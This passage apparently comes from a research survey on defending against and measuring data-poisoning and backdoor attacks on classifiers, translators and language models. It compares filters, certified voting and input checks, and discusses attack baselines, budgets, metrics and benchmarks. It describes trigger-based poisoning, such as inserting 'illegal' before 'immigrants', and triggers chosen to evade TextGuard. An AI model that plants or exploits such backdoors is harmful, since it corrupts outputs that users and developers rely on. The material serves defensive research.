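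Poison that contains an odd trigger word is much easier to find. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) uses a pretrained model that guesses which words in a text have been replaced. It takes the most suspicious word from each training example, keeps the words that are strongly associated with one label, and checks whether deleting each one changes a poisoned classifier's answer. This removed 95% of the poisoned examples with few false alarms. Such a filter has far less to detect when the trigger is an ordinary name in a fluent review. Graf and colleagues (2026) likewise found that rewriting web pages removed gibberish more reliably than fluent false claims.

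### Comparing the two halves of a translation

Defenders can also compare the two halves of a translation pair, because the poisoned half contains something that the other does not. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that uses this mismatch. The filter first runs an automatic word aligner over the corpus to list source phrases with their translations. For each fairly common pairing, such as the German for "immigrants" with "illegal immigrants", it samples sentence pairs that contain the pairing. It then edits the target sentences, either deleting words from the translated phrase or replacing it with the source phrase's most common other translation. If a language model scores enough of the edited sentences as more fluent than the originals, the filter deletes every sentence pair with that pairing.

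The researchers tested the filter on small translators into English. The table shows average attack success rates before and after filtering.

| Attack | German, before | German, after | Czech, before | Czech, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a word ("illegal immigrants") | 89.1% | 20.0% | 89.3% | 23.3% |
| Add a longer phrase | 83.0% | 41.3% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Replace a word ("stop" for "help") | 57.9% | 40.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% |
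| Nonsense trigger, one-word toxin | 46.2% | 27.7% | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Nonsense trigger, longer toxin | 89.0% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 36.8% |
| Plain insertion before back-translation | 34.1% | 5.2% | 38.4% | 12.5% |
| Smuggling through back-translation | 63.8% | 10.7% | 63.8% | 32.3% |

The filter's results varied widely between phrases, which the averages don't show. In the German experiments with a longer added phrase, the filter missed the poison for "vaccine" and "immigrant" but cut the attack's success rate to around zero for the other triggers. In Czech, it found only 2.0% of the poisoned pairs with a longer phrase.

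The filter also did badly against replaced words, finding only 11.5% of the poisoned pairs in German and 7.8% in Czech. "We must stop immigrants" is as fluent as "We must help immigrants", so no edit improves its fluency. The refugee attack that Xu and colleagues demonstrated in 2020 replaces words in this way.

Filtering hardly affected translation quality, lowering BLEU by at most 0.3. The filter also deleted many harmless pairs. In the German replacement test, only 5.5% of the pairs it removed were poisoned, but losing a few hundred pairs matters little in a corpus of this size. The main drawback is the time a neural language model takes to score a very large number of sentences.

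The method also needs a good language model for the target language and accurate word alignment. Wang and colleagues warned in 2024 that such language models rarely exist for languages with little text, which are also the languages where standard filters let most poison through. The Czech results suggest that alignment may matter too. Both sets of translation systems worked into English and used the same language model for filtering, but most attacks still succeeded more often in Czech. The results varied so much between phrases that this difference could be chance.

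### Stopping early and trusting some data more

Training for less time can also weaken an attack. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success rate of the attack whose poison examples name James Bond rose gradually. Stopping early therefore weakens the backdoor while keeping most of the accuracy. This defence requires no knowledge of the attack, but a developer without that knowledge can't measure the attack's success and so has no good rule for when to stop.

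In *TextGuard*, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested an existing defence that reduces the learning rate and the model's capacity. On film reviews, it cut the success of a one-word trigger from 100% to 16.0%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from about 91% to 87%. The defence assumes that a model learns the real task before it learns the backdoor, but a conspicuous trigger can be easier to learn than the task.

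A developer who trusts one part of the data can give it more weight. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2021 against their back-translation attacks by repeating the trusted parallel data during training. On the small system, this gave partial protection but lowered the score by more than 2 BLEU. Much of that loss came from a mismatch in subject matter, because the trusted pairs were transcribed talks and the test was news. The system still scored higher than one trained on the trusted pairs alone, which reached 18.9 BLEU.

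On the larger system, the smuggling attack on Einstein still succeeded 43% of the time when the trusted data had eight times its usual weight. The simple formula for translation collisions shows why extra weight helped so little. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned sentences, $n_t$ the number of clean uses of the name in the trusted data, $n_m$ the number in the back-translated data, and $w$ the weight. The probability of the malicious translation is then

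$$p=\frac{n_p}{n_p+w\,n_t+n_m}.$$

There were 1,024 poisoned sentences, 109 trusted uses of the name and 615 other uses. The formula gives 59% at normal weight and 41% at eight times that weight. The second figure is close to the measured 43%, but this may be luck, since the same formula gave far too low a rate for the production-scale attack by Xu and colleagues. Still, the calculation shows that the protection depends on how often the phrase appears in the trusted data. Reducing the predicted rate to 10% would take a weight of about 79, and no weight would protect a name that never appears in the trusted data. Adding clean instances of a vulnerable phrase, or fine-tuning on clean data at the end, deals with the problem more directly.

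Souly and colleagues weakened a language model's backdoor by further training in 2025, but they already knew which behaviour to correct.

### A limit on each example's influence

Differentially private training caps the effect of every example, whether or not it looks suspicious. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing personal data. At each training step, the developer computes a gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ examples in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise $z$ to the sum:

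$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+z\right).$$

With 100 examples in a batch and a limit of 1 on the size of each example's gradient, each example's own term contributes at most 0.01 to the average gradient. This prevents a few extreme fake reviews from outweighing many ordinary ones, which is how the strongest attacks on linear classifiers work.

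In its strictest form, the method guarantees that adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^{\kappa}$, where a smaller $\kappa$ requires more noise. For $k$ poison examples, the factor is $e^{k\kappa}$. If $\kappa=0.1$, ten poison examples can make a backdoor at most 2.7 times as likely as without them. For 250 examples, the factor is about 70 billion, so the guarantee is useful against a handful of examples but not against attacks of the size that work on translators and language models. The method may protect better in practice than it guarantees.

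*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) treats differentially private training as an alternative to removing outliers. It calls outlier removal brittle because the filter usually depends on training data that the attacker may have poisoned. Differentially private training limits each example's influence by clipping its gradient and adding noise, but this also makes it harder to learn from unusual clean examples. A translation model may have only three sentences from which to learn a rare name, for instance. Rare phrases are also the easiest to poison, so this defence could weaken the few correct examples that protect them.

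### What a certificate promises

Tests against known attacks can't show that a defence will stop a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do to a linear classifier protected by a filter. Let $D$ be the $n$ clean examples, $F$ the set of examples that the filter accepts, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoning budget. For any parameters $\theta$, define

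$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The first term is the average loss on clean data. The second is the most that the poison could add if every poison example were the worst one the filter lets through. Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. That lowest total, and the clean loss included in it, can't exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. Suppose some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.04, no example that passes the filter has a loss above 0.2, and the budget is 30%. The limit is then $0.04+0.3\times0.2=0.10$. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained classifier gets at most 10% of the clean examples wrong.

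Steinhardt and colleagues certified error rates of at most 7% and 10% for two image datasets with 30% poison. They had much less success with text. For emails and film reviews, the upper limit they calculated for the damage was far above what their best attack caused, and that attack already nearly doubled the error rate on reviews.

The certificate also holds only if new data resembles the training data, the filter removes little clean data, and the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training can find the best solution. Neural networks do not meet the last condition. Calculating the certificate also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage.

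A follow-up by the same researchers shows that an idealised filter makes the defence look much stronger than it would be in practice. They replaced the true class averages with averages computed from the poisoned data, as a real developer would have to do. With 30% poison, an attacker could shift these averages and so move the filter's boundary. The error rate on handwritten digits rose from 1% to 40%, although the certified limit with the ideal filter had been 7%. With up to 5% poison, they could still certify that the dataset was safe.

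### Voting among separately trained models

A different kind of guarantee comes from splitting the training set into $m$ parts, training one classifier on each, and taking a vote. Each poison example is in only one part, so $k$ of them can corrupt at most $k$ classifiers. Suppose 101 classifiers vote on an email and "spam" wins by 75 votes to 26. Each corrupted classifier can take one vote from the winner and give it to the loser, which narrows the gap by two. With 24 corrupted classifiers the result is 51 to 50, and the email is still spam. In general, the answer is safe if

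$$k<\frac{M_1-M_2}{2},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the votes for the top two labels.

Defending against even a small share of poison requires splitting the training data into many parts. In an example from Pei and colleagues, poisoning 1% of a set of 5,823 posts labelled for toxicity means about 58 poisoned posts, and withstanding them takes at least 116 parts of about 50 posts each. Classifiers trained on so little data perform poorly. On this dataset, such a method could guarantee a correct answer for only 12.4% of test posts, and on film reviews and news it could guarantee none.

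TextGuard splits the words instead of the examples. A fixed rule assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of $m$ groups, and each classifier receives only its own group's words from every text, sorted into a standard order. A one-word trigger is always in the same group, so it can corrupt only one classifier even if the attacker puts it in thousands of examples. If seven classifiers vote six to one, the answer is safe against any two trigger words, since the worst result is four to three. Rearranging a sentence has no effect because the words are always sorted the same way.

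With 10% of the examples poisoned and a one-word trigger, TextGuard guaranteed correct answers for 36.2% of film reviews, 60.1% of posts and 75.0% of news articles. These are lower limits, but the figure for film reviews is too low to be very reassuring when there are only two possible labels. The method also reduces accuracy, because each classifier receives only fragments. With seven groups, it classified 76.1% of posts correctly when no trigger was present, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier trained on poisoned data.

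The guarantee covers only the effect of the trigger, not the ordinary damage from wrong labels in the poison. When 30% of the examples were poisoned, the guaranteed figure for posts fell to 22.5%. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker uses a few fixed trigger words, but the concealed James Bond poison uses many different words, which could end up in every group.

Pei and colleagues also built a more accurate version that gives up the guarantee. It splits up only the words that look like triggers and gives every classifier the whole test text. The table compares attack success rates against this version with those against ONION, a defence that deletes words a language model scores as out of place. ONION's inventors designed it for inputs to a trained model, but Pei and colleagues applied it to the training data.

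| Data | Trigger | No defence | ONION | TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Odd word | 100% | 23.8% | 15.7% |
| Film reviews | Sentence | 100% | 49.8% | 19.1% |
| Film reviews | Sentence structure | 89.1% | 89.3% | 35.4% |
| News topics | Odd word | 100% | 98.9% | 1.6% |
| News topics | Sentence | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| News topics | Sentence structure | 99.8% | 99.7% | 33.0% |

Across these datasets and the toxicity posts, this version lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points and took about two and a half times as long to train as an undefended classifier. When the poisoned examples had correct labels and the trigger was a sentence, it limited the attack's success rate on film reviews to 17.5%, while the five other defences all left it at 97% or more.

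An attacker who knows how TextGuard works can choose trigger words that fall into different groups. With three such words, the attack's success rate on the toxicity posts rose from 9.7% to 23.2%. The classifier resisted about 77% of the time, but the stricter version could guarantee only 12.3% in the same setting. The guarantee may be very cautious, or a better attack may exist.

### Why translations can't simply be put to a vote

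Voting works for classifiers because there are only a few labels, so sound classifiers often agree. But seven sound translation models could easily produce seven different but correct translations of a long sentence. Each translation would get one vote, so the gap in votes that the guarantee depends on would be zero.

If the translation models vote on one word at a time, a single corrupted choice can change every later vote, because each word depends on the words before it. An attacker who wants to insert "illegal" before "immigrants" has to win only one vote.

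Dividing up the data is also harder for translation than for classification. A classifier may still recognise a favourable review from a seventh of its words, but no translator could produce the right sentence from a seventh of the source. A developer could instead divide the sentence pairs among several translators and have them vote. Xu and colleagues needed only 32 poison instances against a corpus of about 197,000 pairs. If each corrupted a different translator, outvoting them would take at least 65 translators, each trained on about 3,000 pairs. Against the 2,048 instances in their production-scale attack, a developer would need 4,097 translators trained on about 7,000 pairs each, which is too few for any of them to translate well.

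### Removing suspicious words from the input

If the model may already contain a backdoor, the developer can try to remove the trigger from each input. ONION scores every word $x_i$ in a text $x$ by how much the perplexity falls without it,

$$s_i=\text{PPL}(x)-\text{PPL}(x\setminus x_i),$$

and deletes words that score above a threshold. A stray "cf" makes a sentence far less probable, so it stands out. Unusual names can stand out too. A classifier can often lose one without harm, but a translator will leave it out of the translation.

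Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, compared ONION with a check designed for translation. They train a second model on clean data to translate in the reverse direction. For an input $x$ with translation $y$, they make a slightly altered input $x'$, translate it as $y'$, and compute

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x'\mid y')\big|.$$

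A malicious translation contains little information about the source sentence, so the reverse model assigns the source a low probability. If altering the source happens to disable the trigger, the translation becomes normal and the probability rises sharply. A large change in probability therefore suggests a poisoned input.

The table gives results for English-to-German translation. Without any defence, the poisoned translators scored about 28 BLEU on ordinary text.

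| Type of trigger | Caught by ONION | Caught by reverse check | BLEU with ONION | BLEU with reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 95% | 98% | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Sentence structure | 58% | 93% | 13.2 | 28.0 |
| Synonyms | 53% | 94% | 15.5 | 28.0 |
| No added trigger | 52% | 88% | 13.0 | 26.4 |

When the trigger wasn't a rare word, ONION wrongly flagged between 42% and 48% of clean inputs, which is little better than chance, and it halved the quality of ordinary translations.

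The reverse check was tested on an easy case, however. Every poisoned input produced the same four-token malicious sentence, and there was one poisoned example for every two clean ones. That sentence obviously doesn't match a normal source sentence. A translation that is right except for the word "illegal" would match almost perfectly, so the check might well miss it. The method also needs enough clean parallel data to train the reverse model, which is hard to find for small languages, and it slows the service because each check requires at least one extra translation.

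Neither Sun and colleagues nor the makers of the 2022 filter tested their defence on a translator built on a large language model.

### Normalising and redrawing characters

Text that may contain invisible or look-alike characters needs cleaning before it reaches the model. Unicode normalisation converts alternative encodings of the same character to one standard form. For example, it can turn wide Latin letters from East Asian fonts into ordinary ones. But it does not convert a Cyrillic "a" to a Latin one, because the two letters belong to different alphabets. The developer must therefore add rules that delete invisible characters, apply backspaces, and flag words that mix alphabets.

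Deleting invisible and control characters does almost no harm in an English classifier, but it damages legitimate text in other languages. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters within a word from joining, and several South Asian scripts use similar characters to control how consonants combine. Arabic and Hebrew text that contains numbers or Latin names sometimes needs control characters that set the writing direction. A translator that serves many languages therefore can't safely delete them all. It could allow each character only in the scripts that need it, but attackers could still use it there, so speakers of those languages would have less protection than English speakers.

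A more thorough approach is to render the text as an image and read it back with character-recognition software. The model then receives roughly what a human reader would see, so this defence counters invisible characters, look-alikes, reordering and deletions together. However, it adds computing time to every request and introduces recognition errors. A misread digit or name can harm a translation as much as the attack would. These errors are likely to be more common in scripts that the software handles badly.

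Redrawing the text does not stop attacks that use visible text, such as an instruction embedded in a document or a sponge input, which is designed to slow a model down. Systems still need limits on output length and computing time to defend against sponge inputs.

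## Measuring attacks and comparing them across tasks

Published success rates for attacks on different tasks can't be ranked together without adjustment. A 50% success rate on a two-label classifier may mean that the attack had no effect. On a translator, it usually means that the attack put a chosen wrong phrase into half of the test sentences.

### Subtracting what a clean model does

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the attacker wants every review containing the trigger to be labelled "positive". A perfect, unpoisoned classifier gives half the reviews that label, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 50% even without an attack. This baseline may fully account for the 50.3% ASR that Chen, Salem and colleagues measured for one of their triggers on film reviews.

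If the test set contains only negative reviews, the baseline is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Let $b$ be the share of triggered inputs on which a clean model gives the attacker's output, and $a$ the share on which the attack gets it. Provided the attack never loses an input that already favoured the attacker, the share of the remaining inputs that it converts is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

With $a=50\%$, this is zero if $b=50\%$ and 47% if $b=5\%$. The entailment test by Boucher and colleagues had three labels and a baseline of about 33%, so their best rate of 80.0% comes to about 70%.

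Wallace and colleagues took care to separate the effect of poisoning from ordinary errors. They tested their "James Bond" classifier on negative sentences only and measured how often an unpoisoned classifier mislabelled them. Ordinary accuracy was 94.8%, which suggests a baseline error rate of around 5%, so the poison caused nearly all of the 49% success rate. They made the same comparison for text generation, where it matters more because an unpoisoned model also sometimes writes negative text about the iPhone.

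For a translator, the baseline is usually close to zero. A clean German-to-English system would not normally add "illegal" before "immigrants", and Xu and colleagues discarded test sentences whose English side already contained the toxin. The baseline can be higher when the toxin is a common word. Wang and colleagues' multilingual attack used the Indonesian word for "old" as one trigger and "new" as its toxin. A correct translation of a sentence about an old building could easily contain "new", and their main results don't include a clean-model rate to subtract.

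### Exact phrases and loose matches

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists two common tests for generated text. "Exact match" requires the whole output to equal the target, while "contain" requires only that the target appear somewhere in it. Exact match suits a label or a fixed refusal but not a targeted mistranslation, because the rest of the sentence has many acceptable translations.

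Translation researchers therefore search the output itself. Xu and colleagues look for the complete malicious phrase, while Wang and colleagues look for the toxin anywhere in the output. Suppose the toxin is "illegal" and the complete phrase is "illegal immigrants". "Immigrants living in illegal housing" would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. "Illegal migrants" would get the same results, even though it is a real success for the attacker. Both counts come from the same outputs, so a study could report both with almost no extra work.

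Wallace and colleagues also required the exact phrase and checked for it by hand, but on only 36 sentences. If "hot coffee" appeared in 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 58%. The interval for 49 of their 100 film reviews is 39% to 59%. These samples are too small to show that the success rates differ. The translation attack also used up to three times as many poison examples. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, which can be large.

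Output length also affects the result. Sun and colleagues planted a country, name, year or animal in the writing of fine-tuned language models, and the average success rate fell from 34% for 100-word texts to 12% for 1,000-word texts, even though a longer text has more room for the planted word. A comparison between attacks on a one-word label and attacks on a paragraph therefore includes a difference in output length.

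### Several ways to state one budget

In their production-scale experiment, Xu and colleagues added 2,048 poison instances to 29.6 million sentence pairs, of which 6,356 were clean instances of the trigger. Two ways of stating that budget are

$$\frac{2{,}048}{29{,}600{,}000}\approx 0.007\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2{,}048}{6{,}356+2{,}048}=\frac{2{,}048}{8{,}404}\approx 24\%.$$

The second figure shows that nearly a quarter of the translator's examples of the word were false, although the attack looks almost negligible when judged by the first.

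Even the 24% depends on the researchers' decision to remove 3,512 of the corpus's original 9,868 clean instances that overlapped with their poison and test data. Had those stayed in, the poison's share would have been 17%. An attacker would also count the planted pairs that never reach the corpus, which made up more than half of the total in the Bitextor test.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoors showed that the poisoned share of the whole corpus poorly predicts whether a targeted attack will work. The choice of corpus for calculating that share can also be arbitrary. Wang and colleagues' 1,024 poison instances were 0.001% of their entire training set but about 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese data that contained them.

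The share of poisoned examples among training examples that contain the trigger is more informative. In the production-scale experiment, the attack's success rate rose from 0.9% to 96.4% as this share increased from 7% to 56%.

Within a single corpus, though, all measures of the budget rise together, so this series can't show which one matters. The small translators provide a better test, because their success rate rose with the counts even when the trigger share stayed at 50%. Predicting success therefore requires both the number of poison instances and the number of clean instances of the trigger. If there are no clean instances, the trigger share is always 100% and only the poison count helps predict success.

 

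However, the number of poisoned examples is an imprecise measure of how much poison an attack uses. Sun and colleagues' ten poisoned examples were 1% of the fine-tuning examples but 1.8% of the tokens, and mentioning the target five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate.

When an attack targets overall quality, all the clean data counteracts the poison, so the relevant measure is the poison's share of the whole corpus. Papers should report this share in tokens as well as examples, because poisoned examples can be very long, as in the SpamBayes attack.

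### Why BLEU misses a targeted error

A general test set may not contain the trigger. "Immigrant" occurred in about one in 4,700 of the production-scale training pairs. At that frequency, a test set of 2,000 sentences would contain it 0.4 times on average.

Suppose one test sentence does contain it, and the translator inserts "illegal" into the middle of an otherwise perfect 20-word translation. The output now has 21 words, of which 20 match the reference. Of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, 18 of 20, 16 of 19 and 14 of 18 match. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four shares:

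$$100\times\left(\frac{20}{21}\cdot\frac{18}{20}\cdot\frac{16}{19}\cdot\frac{14}{18}\right)^{1/4}\approx 87.$$

That sentence loses 13 points, but spread over 2,000 sentences of similar length, the loss is less than 0.01. By comparison, the scores of Xu and colleagues' poisoned systems varied by 0.4 for no apparent reason.

A test set in which every sentence contains the trigger removes the dilution, but BLEU is still a poor measure of the attack, because it tended to rise on such sentences in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Evaluators have to look for the wrong phrase itself. A developer who doesn't know the phrase could translate sentences about sensitive names with the old and new versions of a system and check which new words appear beside the names.

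Neural metrics such as COMET may help. COMET represents the source, translation and reference as vectors and predicts a human judge's score. In principle, it can detect that "stop refugees" reverses the meaning, while BLEU counts only one mismatched word. But averaging over a general test set dilutes the effect on COMET's score, as it does with BLEU, and one wrong name or digit may barely change the vector for a long sentence. Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues relied on BLEU, so we can't tell from their experiments how much COMET would have caught. Human evaluation has the same problem unless the raters see sentences with the trigger.

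### Measures of broad damage

Accuracy losses are comparable across classifiers if the calculation accounts for guessing. Koh and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 88% to 71%. Guessing would score 50%, so the attack removed 17 of the classifier's 38 percentage points above chance, or 45%. The same calculation works for a task with six labels.

BLEU has no comparable floor, and a point of BLEU means different things in different languages and test sets. Khayrallah and Koehn's copied sentences lowered a translator's BLEU score from 27.2 to 17.6, a 35% drop. We can't conclude from this that the translator became 35% less useful, or that it was damaged less than the film-review classifier.

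Perplexity works well for detecting random gibberish, but the result depends on the threshold and on the language model that does the scoring. Souly and colleagues set their threshold at a rise of 50, but a rise from 10 to 60 is proportionally far bigger than one from 200 to 250. Perplexity also misses the repetition that many slowdown attacks produce, because a word repeated hundreds of times is easy to predict and so scores as good text.

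For slowdowns, Gu and colleagues recommend an amplification factor,

$$AF_M=\frac{M(x_{\text{adv}})}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0\in\mathcal{B}}M(x_0)},$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attack input and $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of ordinary inputs matched to it on task, model, hardware and length. $M$ can be seconds, joules or output tokens, but a factor for one can't stand in for another, since doubling the tokens need not double the time. Researchers shouldn't choose the ordinary inputs by how long the attack ran, because the attack would then influence its own denominator. Timing one input a hundred times doesn't help much either. It measures noise in the timing and gives no information about other attack inputs.

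Gu and colleagues also warn that a tiny denominator can turn a small delay into a very large ratio. Some headline figures are inconsistent. Gu and colleagues describe a paper on object detection whose text reports a more than 300-fold increase in candidate objects, although its table gives a factor of about 188. Percentages cause confusion too. Chen, Song and colleagues measured a 3,154% increase in running time on one translator, which means that it took about 32.5 times as long.

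The most promising common scale is goodput, the number of useful requests a service completes per second. A translation that arrives too late counts as zero, as does a nonsensical one. Gu and colleagues recommend goodput for shared services, but using it requires first deciding how bad or how late a translation can be and still count as useful. The slowdown experiments on translation systems measured individual requests rather than goodput.

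### Results from both tasks

In the table below, only rows with the same letter can be compared directly, because one team ran both tasks in those rows using the same method. A dash in the last column means the main results include no figure.

| Compare | Attack | Model and clean data | Budget | Result | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Integrity, sentiment (Wallace and colleagues) | RoBERTa, 67,439 examples | 50 examples without the trigger | Attacker's label, 49% | Accuracy 94.8%, then at least 94.7% |
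| A | Integrity, German to English (Wallace and colleagues) | Transformer, 160,239 pairs | Up to 150 pairs without the trigger | Exact phrase, over 40% | – |
| None | Integrity, German to English (Xu and colleagues) | Transformer, 29.6 million pairs | 2,048 pairs | Exact phrase, 53.0% | BLEU 40.7, then 40.8 |
| None | Integrity, Indonesian to English (Wang and colleagues) | Multilingual Transformer, 98.78 million pairs | 1,024 Malay–Javanese pairs | Toxin anywhere, 13.3% | BLEU 33.7 before and after |
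| None | Integrity, entailment (Boucher and colleagues) | RoBERTa, already trained | 5 invisible changes per input | Attacker's label, 80.0% (33% with no changes) | Model unchanged |
| None | Availability, film reviews (Koh and colleagues) | Support vector machine, 25,000 reviews | 3% poison | Error rate 12%, then 29% | The damage itself |
| None | Accidental noise, German to English (Khayrallah and Koehn) | Recurrent network, 83 million tokens | Copied sentences, 5% of the clean data | BLEU 27.2, then 17.6 | The damage itself |
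| B | Availability, entailment (Shumailov and colleagues) | RoBERTa, already trained | One input of size 15 | Energy use 1.1 times normal | Model unchanged |
| B | Availability, English to German (Shumailov and colleagues) | Translator, 2018 data | One input of size 15 | Energy use 30.8 times normal | Model unchanged |

The B rows give the most direct comparison because the search, unit and input size are the same. They support the conclusion that a translator is much easier to slow down than an ordinary classifier. The A rows are weaker evidence because, although the attacker's aim was similar in both, the amount of poison, the restrictions on it and the test for success differed.

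Boucher and colleagues also used one method to attack both tasks, but they measured damage to translation with BLEU and damage to classification by the labels the classifiers assigned. Their results show that the method harms both kinds of model, but not which kind it harms more.

### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark fixes the models, data and measures so that different attacks are tested under the same conditions. In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues presented OpenBackdoor, a benchmark for text classifiers, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. They objected that earlier work ignored the difference between releasing a poisoned dataset and releasing a poisoned model, which give an attacker very different powers. They also considered it too narrow to measure only whether predictions flip. A trigger that garbles a sentence may change its label even without a backdoor, so *Backdoor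 Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) adds measures of how far the trigger raises perplexity, introduces grammatical errors and changes the meaning.

Later benchmarks cover large language models. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard pipeline for backdoor attacks on models that generate text. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), this benchmark covers poisoned data, altered parameters, interference with a model's internal states and attacks on its written reasoning. *PoisonBench* (2024) covers poisoned preference data, the examples that teach a model which of two answers people prefer. PoisonForge, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, also measures how often planted content leaks from the poisoned task into others.

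None of these four appears to make a mistranslation the attacker's goal. Sun and colleagues chose three creative-writing tasks because a planted name fits easily into a poem or story. A translation benchmark would need triggers with known numbers of clean instances, focused test sets and several language pairs, including some with little data.

Benchmarks don't settle every disagreement. The TrojAI report says results from BackdoorLLM suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, while Sun and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. The two studies used different attacks, so both could be right. But when studies don't share settings, it is hard to tell why their results differ. For example, a backdoor spread readily between languages in GPT-4o, but none did in the small models in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

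### What a study should report

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which deals mainly with images, recommends stating the threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy and ASR together. It warns against presenting an attack as stealthy when its success rate is low, since an attack that barely works will naturally leave few traces. Work on text needs some further figures:

- The success rate on the same triggered inputs for a clean model trained in the same way, because only the difference is the attack's doing.
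- The exact rule for success, with a strict and a loose count for translations, because the choice can change the result without any change in the model.
- The number of test inputs and training runs, so that readers can judge whether a gap between two rates is more than chance.
- The number of poison instances, clean instances of the trigger and total examples, plus the token counts. Readers can then work out any share they need.
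- The training stage that received the poison, because 32 pairs in fine-tuning did more to Xu and colleagues' large translator than 2,048 did in training from scratch.
- Clean performance on a general test set and on sentences about the trigger, since the first can hide damage to the second.
- How often the attacker's output appears without the trigger, because a backdoor that fires everywhere is easy to notice.
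- For slowdowns, the actual times and token counts for attack inputs and matched ordinary ones, with the hardware, batch size and output limit. A ratio conceals all of these.

A study of a shared service should also report the typical delay for innocent users and the delay for the slowest 1% of their requests, because the average can be acceptable even when some users wait far too long.

Evaluations of an attack should report the attacker's effort as well as the damage. Gu and colleagues separate the one-off effort of developing an attack from the effort of each attempt, and they count failed attempts. Wallace, Stern and Song's attacks on Google's translator succeeded 19% of the time, or about once in five tries. That rate is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs a particular sentence to be mistranslated.
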